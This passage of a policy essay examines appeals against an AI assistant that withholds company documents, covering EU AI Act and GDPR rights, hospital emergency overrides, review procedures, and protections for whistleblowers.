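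The act's timetable weakens the right further. Most of the act has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, leave Article 86 unchanged but postpone the rules on which listed systems count as high-risk to December 2, 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. High-risk systems already in use by that date fall under the act only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company that installs its assistant in November 2027 could therefore owe nobody an explanation under Article 86 unless it later makes significant changes to the assistant's design.

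Neither law covers the secrets for which need-to-know matters most. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them, and the GDPR doesn't apply to national security activities. But because the AI Act's exclusion requires exclusive use, a defense ministry that used one assistant for both intelligence files and staff promotions couldn't rely on it to avoid explaining a promotion.

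AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, published an argument that Article 86 may have little practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. The engineer's most useful right may be the GDPR's right to a copy of her personal data. The log of her requests probably counts as personal data, whether or not the denial affected her significantly. The company could redact parts that would harm others, but the rest might still show that the assistant had withheld something.

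### Emergency override

A doctor treating an unconscious patient can't wait for an appeal. Many hospitals therefore let staff "break the glass", which means opening a record they normally can't access. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual arrangement, in which the doctor has to give a justification, the system logs the access, and someone reviews it afterwards.

Staff may use the override far more often than its designers intended. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had used the override to open about half of 100,000 patient records. Emergencies are unlikely to account for half of the patients. The ordinary rules probably didn't match how patients moved between departments, so staff overrode them to do routine work.

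If an override becomes routine, the later review stops working. One person spending five minutes on each of 50,000 records would need over two years to finish. A nurse who looks up her neighbor's test results is hard to find among thousands of colleagues who had good reasons to use the override. People who have to type a justification ten times a shift also soon type "patient care" without thinking.

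The hospital can use a high override rate to learn where its rules wrongly deny access, which most institutions never find out. If most overrides come from physiotherapists whose patients have changed wards, the hospital can give physiotherapists access when a patient moves. It can keep fixing rules this way until reviewers have time to read every remaining override.

An institution could let people override an AI gatekeeper, but only if the gatekeeper refuses openly. A doctor already knows that her patient has a record, but an engineer who doesn't know that a safety report exists can't ask to open it. An override also suits some secrets better than others. If batteries are catching fire, a company can reasonably let any engineer on the investigation open a safety report and explain why afterwards. It shouldn't let her open the plans for a merger, because reading them once could do all the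 damage.

Under Executive Order 13526, an agency head or a designee can decide to disclose classified information to people who aren't otherwise eligible when there is an imminent threat to life. A company could use a similar rule for its most sensitive files, with a duty officer who can open them at any hour.

### The engineer's appeal

Existing procedures cover most of what the engineer would need, but no single procedure covers all of it. Suppose the battery company had combined them before she asked for the safety report on June 3.

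The assistant still answers "Nothing relevant exists", but a receipt number and the standard line that the answer may be incomplete now appear below that. She has to choose a vent design by Friday and finds it odd that nobody has written about the fault. She clicks a link to have a person check and adds one sentence about the investigation and her deadline.

When a person asks for a check on an answer, software first looks up the receipt in the log. If the assistant gives 50,000 answers a day and people ask for a check on one in a hundred, the software handles 500 checks. If 5% of those involve withheld material, a reviewer has to look at 25, which takes about eight hours at 20 minutes each. People will probably ask more often when an answer looks wrong, so the company might need three or four reviewers. One of them should also read a sample of the checks that the software closed, since a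 report that the search missed won't appear in the log.

Her reviewer is a lawyer who can open the full log and report 211. He didn't help write instruction 14, and he doesn't work under the security office, which wrote it. If he saw only the report's title and label, as the clerk did, he would probably make the same mistake.

The reviewer has two working days to decide an appeal, or four hours if the request concerns safety. If he misses the deadline, the appeal goes to a named senior official. Releasing the report automatically would be dangerous, because a secret could get out whenever a reviewer was ill. Treating silence as a refusal would reward delay, and giving the reviewer a new deadline would be little better.

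He finds that the report is about overheating and that one page mentions a customer's demand for compensation. He can choose a remedy between full access and none:

- the whole report
- the report without that page
- a summary of the findings about vents
- a meeting with someone who has read it

He sends her the report without the page, since she doesn't need it to choose a vent, and asks the legal department whether the page needs protection at all. If she had already chosen the design the report rules out, he would also tell the head of the investigation, because giving her the report wouldn't by itself fix the batteries.

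An employee's manager gets no notice of her appeal. Federal agencies must ensure that nobody retaliates against a person who challenges a classification. The Justice Department's regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires staff who suspect retaliation to report it to the inspector general or the Office of Professional Responsibility. In a company, whoever hears these complaints could report to the board. That person should be able to see the employee's later reviews and assignments, because a manager who wants to punish her is unlikely to mention the appeal.

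So far the company has corrected one denial. The reviewer searches the log for other decisions under instruction 14 and finds, say, 600 requests in which the assistant withheld something because of the new wording. He suspends that wording and has the security office rerun the requests under the old one. Suppose 240 people should have received a document. The company sends each of them the document they were denied, with a short explanation, even though none of them appealed. The official responsible for the gatekeeper then has to explain to the board why nobody caught the mistake in May.

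### Appeals as a way to probe for secrets

A person might try to learn which of 20 suppliers the company plans to buy by asking about each in turn. This also works on appeal if the reviewer replies "There is nothing" about 19 of them and "I can't discuss that" about the twentieth.

The reviewer can avoid revealing whether withheld information exists by giving every unsuccessful appellant the same reply, such as "You have received everything the rules allow you to see." This is true both when nothing exists and when the reviewer has upheld a denial. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, does much the same. When a complaint fails, it says only that it has made no determination in the person's favor, so he can't tell whether the agencies lawfully watched him or never did. This is unsatisfying for an honest complainant, but a judge has at least examined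 his complaint.

An unsuccessful appeal also has to take the same time to answer whether or not the documents exist. If software closes appeals within a second when there are no documents, and a person takes two days over the others, the delay reveals that documents exist. The company could hold every unsuccessful reply until the deadline and still release documents as soon as a reviewer approves them, since a successful appellant is entitled to know that they exist.

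Limiting how many appeals each person can file would also slow down a spy, but it would most restrict people who find many mistakes. A strict limit at the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel would have shut out the few researchers who file most of its appeals. It seems better to have a person look at unusual patterns, such as 20 appeals about 20 suppliers in one afternoon, and ask for an explanation before assuming bad intent. Losing an appeal should never by itself count against anyone.

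### Whistleblowing when an appeal fails

If the reviewer upholds the denial because the company is hiding a dangerous fault, the engineer needs someone outside the company. In the United States, a 2008 law protects employees of consumer product makers who report suspected safety violations to the government. If the batteries go into cars, she may also qualify for a reward. In 2021 regulators awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported engine defects. A 2016 law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official in order to report a suspected violation of the law.

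The European Union requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond to it within three months. Workers may also go straight to a public authority, although the law doesn't override rules on classified information.

A gatekeeper makes whistleblowing harder because the engineer may never see the document that would prove her case. She can still report a pattern, such as three colleagues on the same investigation who were all told that no relevant documents existed. An investigator could use their receipt numbers to identify which log entries to demand. The reporting channel must not run through the assistant, because her report would appear in the log.

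Employees who handle classified information have fewer places to take a complaint. Under a 1998 law, intelligence staff can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. Deliberately withholding information from Congress counts as an urgent concern, so someone who learned that an agency had set its gatekeeper to hide files from a committee could use this route. In 2014 Congress forbade agencies to revoke a person's clearance in retaliation for a lawful report, which matters because *Egan* leaves little outside review of a revocation.

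The route still depends on the agency's head. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence, following advice from the Justice Department, didn't send it to Congress. On September 9 Atkinson wrote to the committees that a complaint existed and that they hadn't received it, but he didn't describe its contents. His letter allowed them to demand the complaint, which they received on September 25 after a subpoena and two weeks of public pressure. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.
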